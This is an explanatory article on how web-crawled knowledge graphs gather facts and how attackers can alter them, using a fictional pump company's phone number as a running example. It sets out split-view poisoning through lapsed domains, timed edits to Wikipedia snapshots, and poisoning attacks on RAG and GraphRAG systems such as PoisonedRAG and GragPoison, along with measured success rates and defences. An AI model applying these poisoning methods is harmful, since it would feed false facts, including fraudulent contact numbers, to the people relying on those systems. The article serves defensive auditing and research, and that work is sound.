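# Web-crawled knowledge bases: how their facts can be altered, traced and audited before AI systems rely on them

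## What a web-crawled knowledge base is and how AI systems use it

A knowledge base stores facts in a form that software can look up directly, without having to interpret prose. Many of the largest are knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Each fact is a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Because the triple (France, member of, European Union) also contains France, a program can follow the link between the two and work out that Paris is the capital of an EU country, even though nobody entered that fact.

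A web-crawled knowledge base takes its triples from public web pages. A crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies pages, gathers the text, and other software turns it into triples. The owner uses the resulting database or sells it as a data feed, by download or on request. Search engines, voice assistants and chatbots use such databases to answer questions like who runs a company or when a shop opens. The person asking seldom sees the source pages, and anyone who can change one of them may be able to change the answer.

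### From a web page to a stored fact

Tarnbeck Pumps, a fictional company, makes drainage pumps and takes customer calls on 0808 157 0142. The number appears on its own website's contact page, in an article in an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, and in two business directories. A data supplier collects the number into a graph, which a retailer's chatbot uses to tell people with a flooded cellar whom to call. The graph should end up containing the triple (Tarnbeck Pumps, customer-service number, 0808 157 0142).

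The supplier starts by choosing sources. It may keep a short list of sites it trusts, search for pages only when a fact is missing, or take whatever its crawler can reach. Diffbot, a Californian company, sells a graph built the third way. On a help page, *Where is data for the Knowledge Graph sourced?*, it gives the source as "Everywhere on the public web." For Tarnbeck, this choice determines whether the supplier uses the directories as well as the company's own site. The result of this step is a set of web addresses from which no triples have yet been extracted.

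The next step is crawling, in which the crawler requests each page and saves a copy, ideally with the time of the visit. The supplier now has four pieces of text, one of which reads "Call our service team free on 0808 157 0142". If Tarnbeck changes its page an hour later, the saved copy stays the same.

Extraction turns the text into triples. The contact page yields ("Tarnbeck Pumps", customer-service number, 0808 157 0142), and one of the directories yields ("Tarnbeck Pump Co.", phone, 0808 157 0142). The subjects are in quotation marks because at this stage they are only strings of text. The extractor can make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with the page. For example, the contact page may also list a sales line and a fax number, and the extractor may record one of those as the customer-service number.

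Entity linking determines which real company each string refers to. The software matches both names to one record, which the supplier might number 4471, and the triples become (company 4471, customer-service number, 0808 157 0142) and (company 4471, phone, 0808 157 0142). A sample record for IBM in Diffbot's *Organization*, the documentation for its company data, contains what look like ordinary mistakes and suggests how matching can go wrong. IBM's email addresses in that record include one at the domain of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking service, and its alternative names include IBM India Private Limited, a subsidiary. The record also lists IBM's shares as trading on the New York Stock Exchange but has "false" in the field for whether the company is publicly traded.

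Fusion merges what the sources have in common and chooses between them where they conflict. Suppose that the second directory still lists an old Tarnbeck number. The software weighs one value against the other, keeps the current number and attaches a score, giving (company 4471, customer-service number, 0808 157 0142) with a confidence of, say, 0.94. In Diffbot's system the score runs from zero to one, and according to Diffbot's *Confidence Score* the company discards any fact below 0.5 but shows customers the score for only some of the rest. An undated glossary entry, Diffbot's *Origin*, puts the average at three origins per fact, an origin being a place where the company found the data. Three origins are less reassuring than they sound if the directories copied the number from the encyclopedia. (How an attacker can exploit extraction, linking and fusion is a subject of its own.)

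Some stored facts never appeared on any page because the software inferred them from other facts. Diffbot's documentation page *Origin* gives the example of a firm whose site places it in Menlo Park, California. The software may infer from this that the firm is in the United States. If the city is wrong, the country could be wrong too.

The supplier then has to keep the graph current. Diffbot builds a new graph every four to five days and says it does so without human supervision. Its release notes, *NL API Summarization*, describe a component that also lets it update companies and people between builds. A newly built graph can still contain old facts. The date on a record is the date of the most recently visited of all its origins, according to Diffbot's *crawlTimestamp*, and the IBM sample has 6,912 origins. A news story fetched this morning can thus put today's date on a record whose phone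 number comes from a page the crawler last visited years ago. For Tarnbeck, a refresh changes only the date beside the triple.

In the last step, delivery, the customer can load a complete copy or request records one at a time. Diffbot offers a query language for searching and a service called Enhance. According to Diffbot's *Knowledge Graph*, a customer uploads names or web addresses to Enhance and gets back everything the graph holds on the matching entities (Diffbot's word for things such as people and companies). The retailer's chatbot receives (Tarnbeck Pumps, customer-service number, 0808 157 0142), and probably little else. In the IBM sample, the phone number field holds two numbers, with no source next to either and no label to distinguish a customer line from a switchboard. The list of origins is attached to the record as a whole and, according to Diffbot's *All Entities*, appears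 only when the customer requests an extended format.

### Wikidata, Google's Knowledge Graph and Diffbot

Suppliers differ in who enters the facts and how much an outsider can learn about where they came from. Wikidata, Wikipedia's openly edited sister database, is the most transparent of the three large systems described here. Volunteers and their automated tools write its entries, and anyone can read the history of each edit. It opened in 2012 and now has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. An item is the entry for one thing, and each statement in it can have its own reference. According to *Reference Statistics in Wikidata Topical Subsets*, a 2021 paper, Wikidata's policy requires a reference for every statement unless the statement is common knowledge, itself points to an external source, or belongs to an item that serves as a source for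 others. Editors don't always follow this policy, and in August 2020 about a quarter of statements had no reference.

Copies of the data do not always include those references. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) announces a public copy of Wikidata with 8.08 billion triples. A "truthy" release keeps only the top-ranked values for each property and leaves out the references. Queries to the live service can also return incomplete results. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation finished splitting Wikidata's query service in two on 20 January 2026. Records of scholarly articles, about a third of all items, moved to a separate service because the ageing query software could not handle all the data. Editing continues in one place, and the foundation plans to have a new query engine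 by summer 2027. Until then, a program that queries only the main service will find no scholarly articles there, but an empty result does not mean that no such article exists. Bluerasberry declares an interest, having worked on a tool that the split disrupted, which affects the paper's complaints about governance more than its account of what changed.

Google built its Knowledge Graph for its own search engine, where it supplies the boxes of facts ("knowledge panels") that appear beside or among the results. In a May 2020 blog post, Google said the graph held 500 billion facts about five billion entities, drawn from hundreds of sources, and named Wikipedia as a common one. Its current help page lists public sources, licensed data such as sports scores and share prices, and information directly from content owners, but doesn't name any of the public sources. An outsider can therefore learn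 the kinds of source involved but often cannot trace a given fact. Local businesses have more control than most because they can manage their own contact numbers through a business profile, so Tarnbeck can enter the right number itself if it qualifies.

Diffbot, by contrast, exists to sell its graph to others. The company advertises over 10 billion entities and trillions of facts. Its glossary, however, gives an average of 22 to 25 facts per entity, which implies about 250 billion facts in all. The glossary may be old, but a buyer should treat either total as rough. Diffbot argues that full automation lets it cover the colleagues, customers and suppliers that people deal with every day, and says that Google's graph relies on Wikipedia and on hundreds of employees and contractors. Although Diffbot is describing a competitor, its point about coverage is plausible. But small firms like Tarnbeck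 have few pages about them, so there is less to check any one page against.

Diffbot discloses more about its sources than Google does, but in a less convenient form than Wikidata. A customer can get the web addresses behind a record (560 for Apple, in the company's example) and the time of the latest visit to each. However, the standard company record does not show which page the phone number came from. Diffbot's *KnowledgeGraph Sources* also names some of the databases that the company takes in, mostly official ones about places, and lists Wikidata as a source for organizations, places and people. A buyer who checks a Diffbot fact against Wikidata may therefore be checking it against the source it was copied from.

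### How the data reach an AI system

A language model can learn Tarnbeck's number during training, when its developer adjusts the model's numerical weights to fit a large amount of text. Some of that text may come from web pages that also feed a knowledge base, or from the knowledge base itself, written out as sentences. The trained model has no row for Tarnbeck that anyone could look up and edit. If the number is wrong, the developer can train the model further or wait for the next model. In the meantime, the usual remedy is to include the correct number in the model's input when someone asks for it.

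Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, routinely does that. When a customer asks how to reach Tarnbeck, software searches a collection of documents, places the best matches in the model's input and has the model answer from them. To correct the answer, the operator replaces the bad document and updates the search index, which can take minutes. In GraphRAG, software first turns the documents into a knowledge graph, and the system draws its answer from the graph. Microsoft Research published a well-known version in 2024, in which a language model extracts the graph and writes summaries of groups of related entities in advance. To complete a correction there, the operator has to fix the document and then rebuild the affected triples and any summary that repeats the old number.

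An agent, meaning a language model that can call other software, may instead send a structured query to the database and read the value that comes back. Diffbot's *Dates and Timestamps* gives an example in the company's query language, `type:Organization crawlTimestamp<=1y`, which returns every organization with at least one origin crawled in the past year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in January of that year that Diffbot had released a language model trained on a small amount of data and taught to search the company's graph for facts. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, as working together with the Knowledge Graph, and AI Mode, then an opt-in experiment, as taking facts from it directly. Google also rewarded the AI Mode model during training for fetching supporting facts from sources outside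 the model, such as the graph.

Of the three routes, a live database query picks up corrections fastest, because each query returns the supplier's current value. Retrieval is nearly as fast when the operator controls the documents, and training is by far the slowest. But the speed of the live route depends on the supplier. Google reviews corrections from the verified subjects of its knowledge panels within a few days, though it sometimes takes longer. A customer who works from a downloaded copy keeps the old value until the next import. If the supplier corrects the stored value but the source web page stays wrong, the next rebuild may bring the error back.

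### Integrity, and three ways for a fact to be wrong

Data have integrity when nobody has changed them without authority and people can trust them for their stated use. Both conditions are needed on the open web. If anyone is allowed to edit an encyclopedia, a swindler may change Tarnbeck's phone number there without breaking any access rule, but customers can't trust the new number. Integrity also doesn't guarantee truth. If Tarnbeck mistypes its own number, every later step may copy the error exactly.

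A wrong fact results from honest error, staleness or deliberate alteration. Suppose the retailer's chatbot has one of the following triples instead of the correct one.

| Stored triple | How the number got there |
|---|---|
| (Tarnbeck Pumps, customer-service number, 0808 157 0124) | A directory employee swapped the last two digits |
| (Tarnbeck Pumps, customer-service number, 0808 157 0063) | Tarnbeck gave up this line two years ago, and a directory still lists it |
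| (Tarnbeck Pumps, customer-service number, 0808 157 0977) | A fraudster edited the encyclopedia article and answers this line |

The chatbot receives only the left-hand column. Each entry is a well-formed phone number attached to the right company, so all of them would pass a format check. A confidence score does not reliably separate correct numbers from wrong ones either, since a stale number may appear on more pages than a new one. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google built a statistical model that estimates whether a wrong triple came from the extraction software or from the web page, and that rates each site by the share of its facts that are correct. Their method helps mainly with honest errors, because a site with thousands of accurate facts and one planted number would still rate well.

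How to respond to a wrong fact depends on its cause. A typing error needs one correction, and a stale number needs a fresh crawl. If someone planted the number, an investigator should look for that person's other changes. To identify the cause, the investigator needs the page as the crawler saw it, the date of the visit and the page's earlier versions, but a feed of bare triples includes none of these.

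## How source pages are changed before a crawler copies them

An attacker may be able to put a wrong number in Tarnbeck's record just by changing a page that the supplier's crawler is about to copy. Anyone who accepts or checks a feed should therefore find out who can edit each source.

### Who can write to each source

A site's owner, its staff and any agency that maintains it can change its pages. If the site is openly edited, anyone else can change them too. Many pages also carry text from visitors, such as comments, reviews and business listings. If the owner stops paying for the domain name, whoever registers it next controls every page under it. An intruder may also break into the site, or take over a part of it that the owner has forgotten. For Tarnbeck's four sources, including a small fictional directory called Drainlist, the list of who can change the pages might look like this.

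| Source | Who can change the number there | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnbeck's contact page | Tarnbeck's staff, its web agency, an intruder | When the domain registration runs out, and who hosts the page |
| Encyclopedia article | Anyone | How quickly editors reverse false edits to that article |
| Large business directory | The directory's staff, anyone who can claim a listing | Whether staff check a change before it appears |
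| Drainlist | Its owner, or the next person to register the domain | Whether anyone still maintains the site |

This is practical for a supplier with a few hundred approved sites. For a graph like Diffbot's, the list has to include anyone who can publish a new web page. A buyer can still ask for the sources for the fields where a wrong value would do the most harm, such as phone numbers.

Comments are easy to overlook because they appear on pages whose owners may be trustworthy. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planted comments, without posting any on live sites. A standard tool that strips out menus and other clutter left 71.9% of the comments in the text. The filters that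 developers use to select training text for language models then removed most of the affected pages, so planted text from about 0.13% of all pages would reach the training data. A graph supplier has little reason to use the same filters. Without them, planted comments would survive on roughly 2.4% of pages, although this assumes the attacker could post in every comment system, and an extractor may ignore comments. Advertisements would not work for this purpose because their content doesn't appear in the plain text taken from the page.

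Intruders can sometimes change what a site shows without breaking a password. A company may point a subdomain, such as help.tarnbeck.example, at a rented cloud service and later cancel the service without removing the pointer. Someone else can then claim the abandoned address and decide what the subdomain shows. In the cases that *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) covers, 98.5% of the parent domains were more than a year old, and most were more than ten years old. Attackers wanted these domains for their reputation with search engines. A supplier that trusts pages because their domains are old would trust the hijacked pages too.

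### Split-view poisoning: a page changes after someone has checked it

Owners rent domain names for a year or more at a time. If they stop paying, the name eventually goes back on sale, and links to it from other sites still work. According to *Quantification and Modeling of Broken Links Prevalence in Hyper Traffic Websites Homepages* (2024), Microsoft failed to renew passport.com in 1999, and a helpful user paid the fee. The same paper describes a 2021 case in which attackers registered a lapsed domain connected with a defunct WordPress plugin and used it to inject malicious code.

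*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can also use lapsed domains to alter AI training data. The datasets in the study are lists of image addresses with captions. Publishers distribute only the lists because storing billions of images is expensive and may raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original sites, perhaps years later, and may get different images from the ones the publisher saw. Anyone who has bought a domain in the meantime can choose what its addresses return, an attack the paper calls split-view poisoning. The attacker doesn't need to know when a download will happen, because every download after the purchase returns the attacker's images.

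To find out how much an attacker could buy, the team looked up every domain in the datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. For 60 dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of 408 million and 747 million images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. For 1,000 dollars, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% across ten datasets. The team updated its table in 2023, adding three newer datasets, and the minimum shares there range from 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was already exposed on the day it came out, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the first domains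 had lapsed by then.

Even these small shares can be enough, because the attack doesn't need many images. The researchers simulated it on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the collection, and training a model on the result. The model mislabelled the chosen picture as intended for 60% of the targets. The researchers also bought six lapsed domains per dataset, returned only error messages to anyone requesting an image, and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

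The team also checked whether anyone had already carried out such an attack, by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M, a dataset for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed since the release, but the team found no domain with the pattern of an attack. This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked those two collections through lapsed domains by 2022. It is weak evidence about knowledge graphs, which the team did not examine, and about later years, in which investigators have documented campaigns to plant false text for AI systems.

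### Frontrunning poisoning: an edit timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids bulk users to crawl the live site and gives them snapshots instead. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program reaches it, so the snapshot keeps the false text even though editors may remove it from the live page ten minutes later. A false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the page is copied, because volunteers reverse much of Wikipedia's vandalism within minutes.

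The attack depends on knowing when the program will reach the article. In 2022, snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of articles in order of ID number, and the whole run took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time, and the pace hardly varied between runs. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict the time for any article with one sum:

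`predicted time = new start + (previous copying time − previous start)`

If the last run started at midnight and copied Tarnbeck's article at 9:40, the next run should copy it at about 9:40 too. The snapshot doesn't record copying times, so the researchers worked them out from the edits. If a snapshot includes an edit from 9:25 but lacks one from 9:55, the program copied the article between those times. Edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the interval further. Most predictions were correct to within about half an hour.

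The researchers estimated how long false edits last by examining 18 months of edits. They identified reversals from the wording of editors' comments and measured the time between each reversal and the edit just before it. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after that edit.

Carlini and colleagues used these two measurements to calculate how often an attack would succeed. An edit fails if it is made after the article is copied, or if editors reverse it before then. Suppose the program copies Tarnbeck's article at some unknown time between 9:25 and 9:55. An edit at 9:30 might be too late, so the calculation gives it a score of zero. An edit at 9:20 is certainly early enough, but it may have to last until 9:55. Only about a third of the edits in the sample lasted that long, so its score is about a third. They averaged these scores over all articles for different lead times, and the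 best lead time gave a success rate of 6.5%.

The 6.5% is the average chance that a single attempt on an article succeeds. Editing limits and bans would stop anyone from altering 6.5% of Wikipedia in one night, as the paper acknowledges. For one chosen article, the odds may be better than 6.5%, because the calculation assumes the worst end of every interval for the attacker, who can also put the false text back after a reversal. The data on reversals also cover only edits that somebody noticed. A phone number with a few changed digits looks much less like vandalism than an obscenity, so it might last longer. On the other hand, the researchers picked the best lead time in hindsight, which a real attacker couldn't do.

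In the same analysis, 22 of the 35 other language editions tested were easier targets than English. Success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied.

### What changes when the target is a knowledge graph

Unlike a downloaded training set, which does not change, a knowledge graph is regularly refreshed by its supplier. A false value can therefore enter at any refresh and be removed at a later one if somebody has corrected the source page by then. How long it stays depends on how often the crawler returns to that page. If the crawler visits once a month, a false edit that lasted ten minutes on the encyclopedia could stay in the graph for a month.

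Refreshes also give the attacker more attempts. If each monthly attempt independently had a 6.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried for a year would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, since editors who have reversed the same false number three times will probably protect the article.

For a knowledge graph, the split between two views falls between the day the supplier approved a site and the day its crawler next visits, because the supplier's customers don't download the source pages themselves. Someone who takes over a site in that gap can write the company name, the label and the number, whereas the buyer of an image domain could replace only the pictures because the dataset's captions were fixed. The image attack used 1,000 pictures, but one page may be enough to change one fact if the false value gets through extraction,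 linking and fusion.

Frontrunning carries over most directly to graphs built from Wikipedia's snapshots. One example is DBpedia, a public knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. An engineer's note on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, mentions software that DBpedia wrote to read the snapshot files. Suppliers that run their own crawlers seldom publish a timetable, but site owners can see the visits in their server logs, and many crawlers are easy to recognize. In Carlini and colleagues' logs, 77% of the requests carried the identifying text of a single download tool. A dishonest owner could use such logs to learn when a crawler tends to visit, or could show the crawler one page and human visitors another. A supplier can guard against the second trick by fetching a sample of pages again from a different network, with an ordinary browser.

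### Random order, delayed intake and Wikimedia's snapshots in 2026

If the snapshot program copied articles in random order, an attacker couldn't time an edit to the minute. Editors on the English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a snapshot copied in random order over 24 hours would miss about 89.5% of false edits. The protection is weaker if the attacker restores the edit from other accounts.

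Another option is to copy a page, hold the copy for a while, and apply any reversals that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to the same paper, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of false edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. But when Tarnbeck really does change its number, the chatbot will give out the old one for an extra day. Waiting also does nothing unless somebody is watching the page, and quiet articles get less attention than busy ones, while abandoned directories get none.

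The researchers told Wikimedia about the attack and both remedies, and its staff acknowledged the weakness. Wikimedia has since changed how it makes snapshots, mainly to simplify the software and make it more reliable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records the decision of 12 January 2026, which introduced a new set of exports and ended the mid-month run but included neither random order nor a holding period. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*, a staff member confirmed that the database tables Wikimedia releases alongside the text, formerly produced on the 1st and 20th, now come out only on the 1st. An attacker therefore has one chance a month instead of two, but a false edit that gets in stays in the newest snapshot for a whole month.

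The new exports come from a stored table of page content, which a stream of edits keeps up to date. Under the 2024 design in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, software compares this table with the live databases every day for recent edits and every month for the full history. The comparison finds edits that went missing or arrived damaged, but it will not find a false phone number, because the table and the live database both contain it. The monthly export job starts on the 1st, and in a test run with complete edit histories it took about 26 hours for the English Wikipedia and more than three days for Wikidata, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*.

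By August 2026, Wikimedia was marking the older text snapshots as deprecated on its downloads page and recommending the new exports. The older system still exists, and in the discussion of the January decision, a staff member said there was no plan to remove its file of current articles, which several volunteers' tools depend on. The 6.5% estimate describes the 2022 process, so a current estimate for either system would require new measurements.

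A supplier can add its own delay without waiting for Wikimedia to do so. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers a live stream of every change, as well as scheduled snapshots and single articles on request. A supplier that fed the stream directly into its graph would receive a false edit at once, and the reversal whenever an editor made it. If the supplier first held each change to a phone number for a day, editors would reverse many of the false ones before they reached a customer.

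### Hashes, and pages that change for good reasons

The standard defence against split-view poisoning is a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change. The publisher computes the hash of each image when collecting it and includes the hash in the list. The user's software computes the hash again after downloading the image and discards the image if the two hashes differ. US and allied security agencies recommended this measure in joint guidance in 2025.

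Hashes detect every change, including harmless ones. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M images from 2018 and downloaded the collection again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Sites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would have discarded more than half of the surviving images to exclude an attack that the team had found no example of. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can craft a false image that passes.

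After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B) published hashes of the image contents. The researchers also added an optional check to the most popular download tool. Hashes help only if the download tool checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all. A reviewer objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these protections. Their own table supports this, except for the two face datasets.

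The supplier of a knowledge graph cannot use a hash of a source page to decide what to accept. The supplier revisits the page because it may have changed, and a new advertisement or footer date alters the hash just as a new phone number does. Hashes are still useful for showing which pages have changed since the last visit, so that the supplier can look more closely at those. They also work well for checking saved copies and delivered files, which should not change.

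### Checking whether a domain has changed hands

A change of owner is a better warning sign than a change of text, because it is rarer. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that verify who controls a domain and then rely on the result. Maven Central, a public repository of Java software, verifies a publisher's domain once and lets the publisher use the matching name indefinitely. By March 2026, the domain registration behind 15.2% of its 31,853 such names had ended. The share was 23.8% in a system that links domains to cryptocurrency wallets and also checks once. A newer version of that system checks at every use, so it has no outdated links. For web security certificates, which expire, the share was about 2.7% among newly registered domains. A supplier that approves a directory once and crawls it for years is in much the same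 position as Maven Central, although the share of lapsed domains among its sources could be quite different.

The simplest test is to compare the domain's registration date with the date the supplier approved the site. Many domain registries provide the registration date through a public lookup service called RDAP. If the current registration began after the approval, the old registration ended and someone took out a new one. Where the registration date is unavailable, the next best evidence is a long absence from the internet's address records. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues used a threshold of 80 days, about the time an expired name usually takes to pass through its grace periods and be deleted. They also found that most lapses in the two check-once systems came just after an anniversary of the registration, so a yearly check soon after that date would catch many of them.

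The test misses some changes of owner. A domain sold before it expires keeps its registration date, and privacy rules usually hide the owner's name. Some country domains, such as Germany's .de, give no registration dates through RDAP, and Estonia's .ee has no RDAP service. A buyer who registers a name the moment it becomes available may leave no long gap in the address records, so only the registration date will reveal the change. The test also doesn't detect a hijacked subdomain, because the parent domain's registration stays the same.

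PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, runs a check of this kind. It looks for expired domains in its users' email addresses, because someone who buys such a domain could receive password resets and take over the account. According to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), it had withdrawn verification from over 1,800 addresses since early June of that year. PyPI acknowledges that the check isn't perfect.

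Now suppose that Tarnbeck's supplier approved Drainlist in March 2023, and that Drainlist's owner retired and let the domain registration expire on 10 January 2026. The site goes offline, the grace periods pass, and the name becomes available at the end of March. On 2 April a fraudster registers it, restores the old pages from a web archive and changes only Tarnbeck's number, to 0808 157 0977. The crawler returns on 6 April and copies the page from the same address as before, and the extractor produces ("Tarnbeck Pumps", customer-service number, 0808 157 0977).

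A hash comparison would flag the page, along with thousands of others that changed that week. Holding the new number for a day wouldn't help, because Drainlist has no editors to correct it. The domain's registration date would help. It is 2 April 2026, three years after the approval, so the supplier should set aside everything from Drainlist until someone has looked at the site. Even without that date, weeks of failed visits followed by a sudden recovery should raise the same suspicion. But if the fraudster had bought the domain from the retiring owner in December, the registration date would be unchanged and the site could have stayed online throughout. The supplier would then have to notice that Drainlist's new number differs from the one on Tarnbeck's own website.

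## How false text becomes a fact in the graph

After the crawler visited Drainlist on 6 April, the supplier had a saved page and one false triple, ("Tarnbeck Pumps", customer-service number, 0808 157 0977). The retailer's chatbot can't give out that number unless the triple gets through entity linking and fusion. Many false sentences never become triples.

### Where a false sentence drops out

Extraction software discards much of the text on a page, but it does not check whether the text it keeps is true. It keeps a sentence only if it can find a thing, a relation and a second thing or value in it, and a supplier may limit the software to a fixed list of relations. Drainlist's page passes easily because it has a company name, a label and a number in a regular layout. A comment complaining that Tarnbeck never answers the phone would yield no number.

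Even when nobody plants false text, the accuracy of these graphs varies widely. In the original release of NELL, which a university program built by reading web pages, about 55% of the triples were correct. About 95% were correct in YAGO, which was built largely from the more orderly parts of Wikipedia. A planted false triple doesn't stand out in a graph like NELL because so many others are also wrong.

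Entity linking compares the name on the page, and details such as the address, with the supplier's existing records. Drainlist's restored page still has Tarnbeck's real address, so the software matches the page to company 4471. If the match had failed, the software would have opened a second record for Tarnbeck, and the false number would be in a duplicate that the chatbot might never look up. Software that matches too readily can give Tarnbeck the phone number of a similarly named firm by accident, and an attacker could cause the same error with a page about an invented company.

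Tarnbeck's own site, the encyclopedia and the large directory all give 0808 157 0142, so at fusion a supplier that weighs its sources would probably drop Drainlist's false number. The false number survives if the supplier prefers whatever it crawled last, or if the field accepts several values, like the phone field in Diffbot's sample record for IBM. It also survives if no other source gives a number of that kind.

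In GraphRAG systems, by contrast, a language model lists the entities and relations in each passage and describes them in ordinary prose, and the software merges entries with the same name. It typically doesn't choose between two phone numbers, so Tarnbeck's description may contain both. Microsoft's version also summarizes groups of entities, which it calls communities. When a question comes in, the system ranks entities, relations and summaries and passes the highest-ranked ones to the model that writes the answer.

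Ranking can therefore still exclude the false number, or the model may receive both numbers and use the true one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) cites an experiment in which systems retrieved planted triples for most of the attacked questions but used them in only about half of those answers.

### Why text that fools ordinary RAG often fails

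Most studies use an attack called PoisonedRAG as a baseline. For each question that the attacker wants answered wrongly, a language model writes a few short passages asserting the wrong answer. The attacker adds the question to each passage so that a search for text similar to the question will find the passage. Ordinary RAG passes the retrieved passages mostly unchanged to the model that answers the question.

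*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this attack on ordinary RAG, Microsoft's GraphRAG, and LightRAG, a lighter open-source system that searches both a graph and the original passages. The tests used four sets of about 300 questions that each require combining at least two facts. The table shows how many questions the systems answered wrongly after the attack.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
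|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (the public MuSiQue set) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Computer security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Extraction provides part of the protection. The half of the passage that makes it easy to find is a question, which states no fact and so yields no usable triple. The model may also leave out the false claim. If the same stretch of text also contains the true statement, the model tends to write a description that agrees with it.

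A planted claim that gets into the graph tends to rank low, because GraphRAG favours relations whose entities have many other connections. Liang and colleagues give the example of a question about how to defend against Stuxnet, a real piece of malware. The correct answer is linked to Stuxnet through an attack technique that many other entries mention, whereas the planted answer introduces an entity with a single link. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) add that planted triples usually form small communities with little connection to the rest of the graph, and that the system favours large communities. They also explain why the system is seldom affected by hidden commands addressed to the model, which name no entities or relations and so don't enter the graph.

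The figures in the table make GraphRAG look more vulnerable than it is because Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, including mistakes the system would have made anyway. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that supported the attacker's chosen falsehood. By that measure, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 79.8% of questions against ordinary RAG. Against GraphRAG, it succeeded on 40.1% in local search, which starts from the entities closest to the question, and on 10.7% in global search, which uses the community summaries.

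### Planting a fact that other facts support

If a false claim is left out of the answer because it is isolated, an attacker can try adding related claims to support it. Liang and colleagues used this idea in an attack called GragPoison, which targets a fact that several questions depend on. For example, detecting Stuxnet and stopping it both require knowing which technique it uses, so one false statement about the technique can make the answers to both questions wrong.

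The attacker uses a language model to identify which facts the questions share. For each fact, the model then writes a competing claim and a reason why the old fact no longer holds, so that the two don't flatly contradict each other. Further text connects the new claim to other entities, which raises its rank and enlarges its community. Going from none of these supporting relations to three improved the success rate by 40% to 60%, while going from five to ten added only about 1%.

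The attack made Microsoft's GraphRAG answer 75.8% to 96.4% of questions incorrectly, depending on the question set, and used 16% to 32% less planted text per question than PoisonedRAG. The paper's headline figure of 98% comes from the computer-security questions in a test where the attacker already knew the relevant part of the graph. When the attacker needed one particular wrong answer, as a phone fraudster would, the attack succeeded about 74% to 95% of the time.

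Liang and colleagues tried four defences:

- Rewording the questions lowered the success rate by at most 4.3 percentage points.
- Letting the model draw on its own general knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8 points.
- Generating three answers and comparing the reasoning behind them stopped roughly a tenth of the attacks on the geography and medicine questions, and did not work for computer security.
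- A filter for text that a language model finds hard to predict did no better than chance on passages written by GPT-4o. On passages from a weaker model, catching 80% of the planted text meant also flagging 60% of the genuine text.

Labelling sources by credibility is more effective. According to He, such labels cut GragPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. He also found that a related defence, a filter that withholds passages from unapproved documents, still let a withheld document's wording reach the model in 14 of 16 cases. This happened because the graph's descriptions contained the wording without recording its source. The document in that test was a legitimate amendment, but planted text reached the model the same way.

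Other researchers have had less success with GragPoison. In local search, Chen and colleagues got their chosen answer on 80.2% of the MuSiQue questions, close to the original result, but on only 28.7% of a set of medical questions. In global search, their average over three question sets was 10.7%, the same as for PoisonedRAG.

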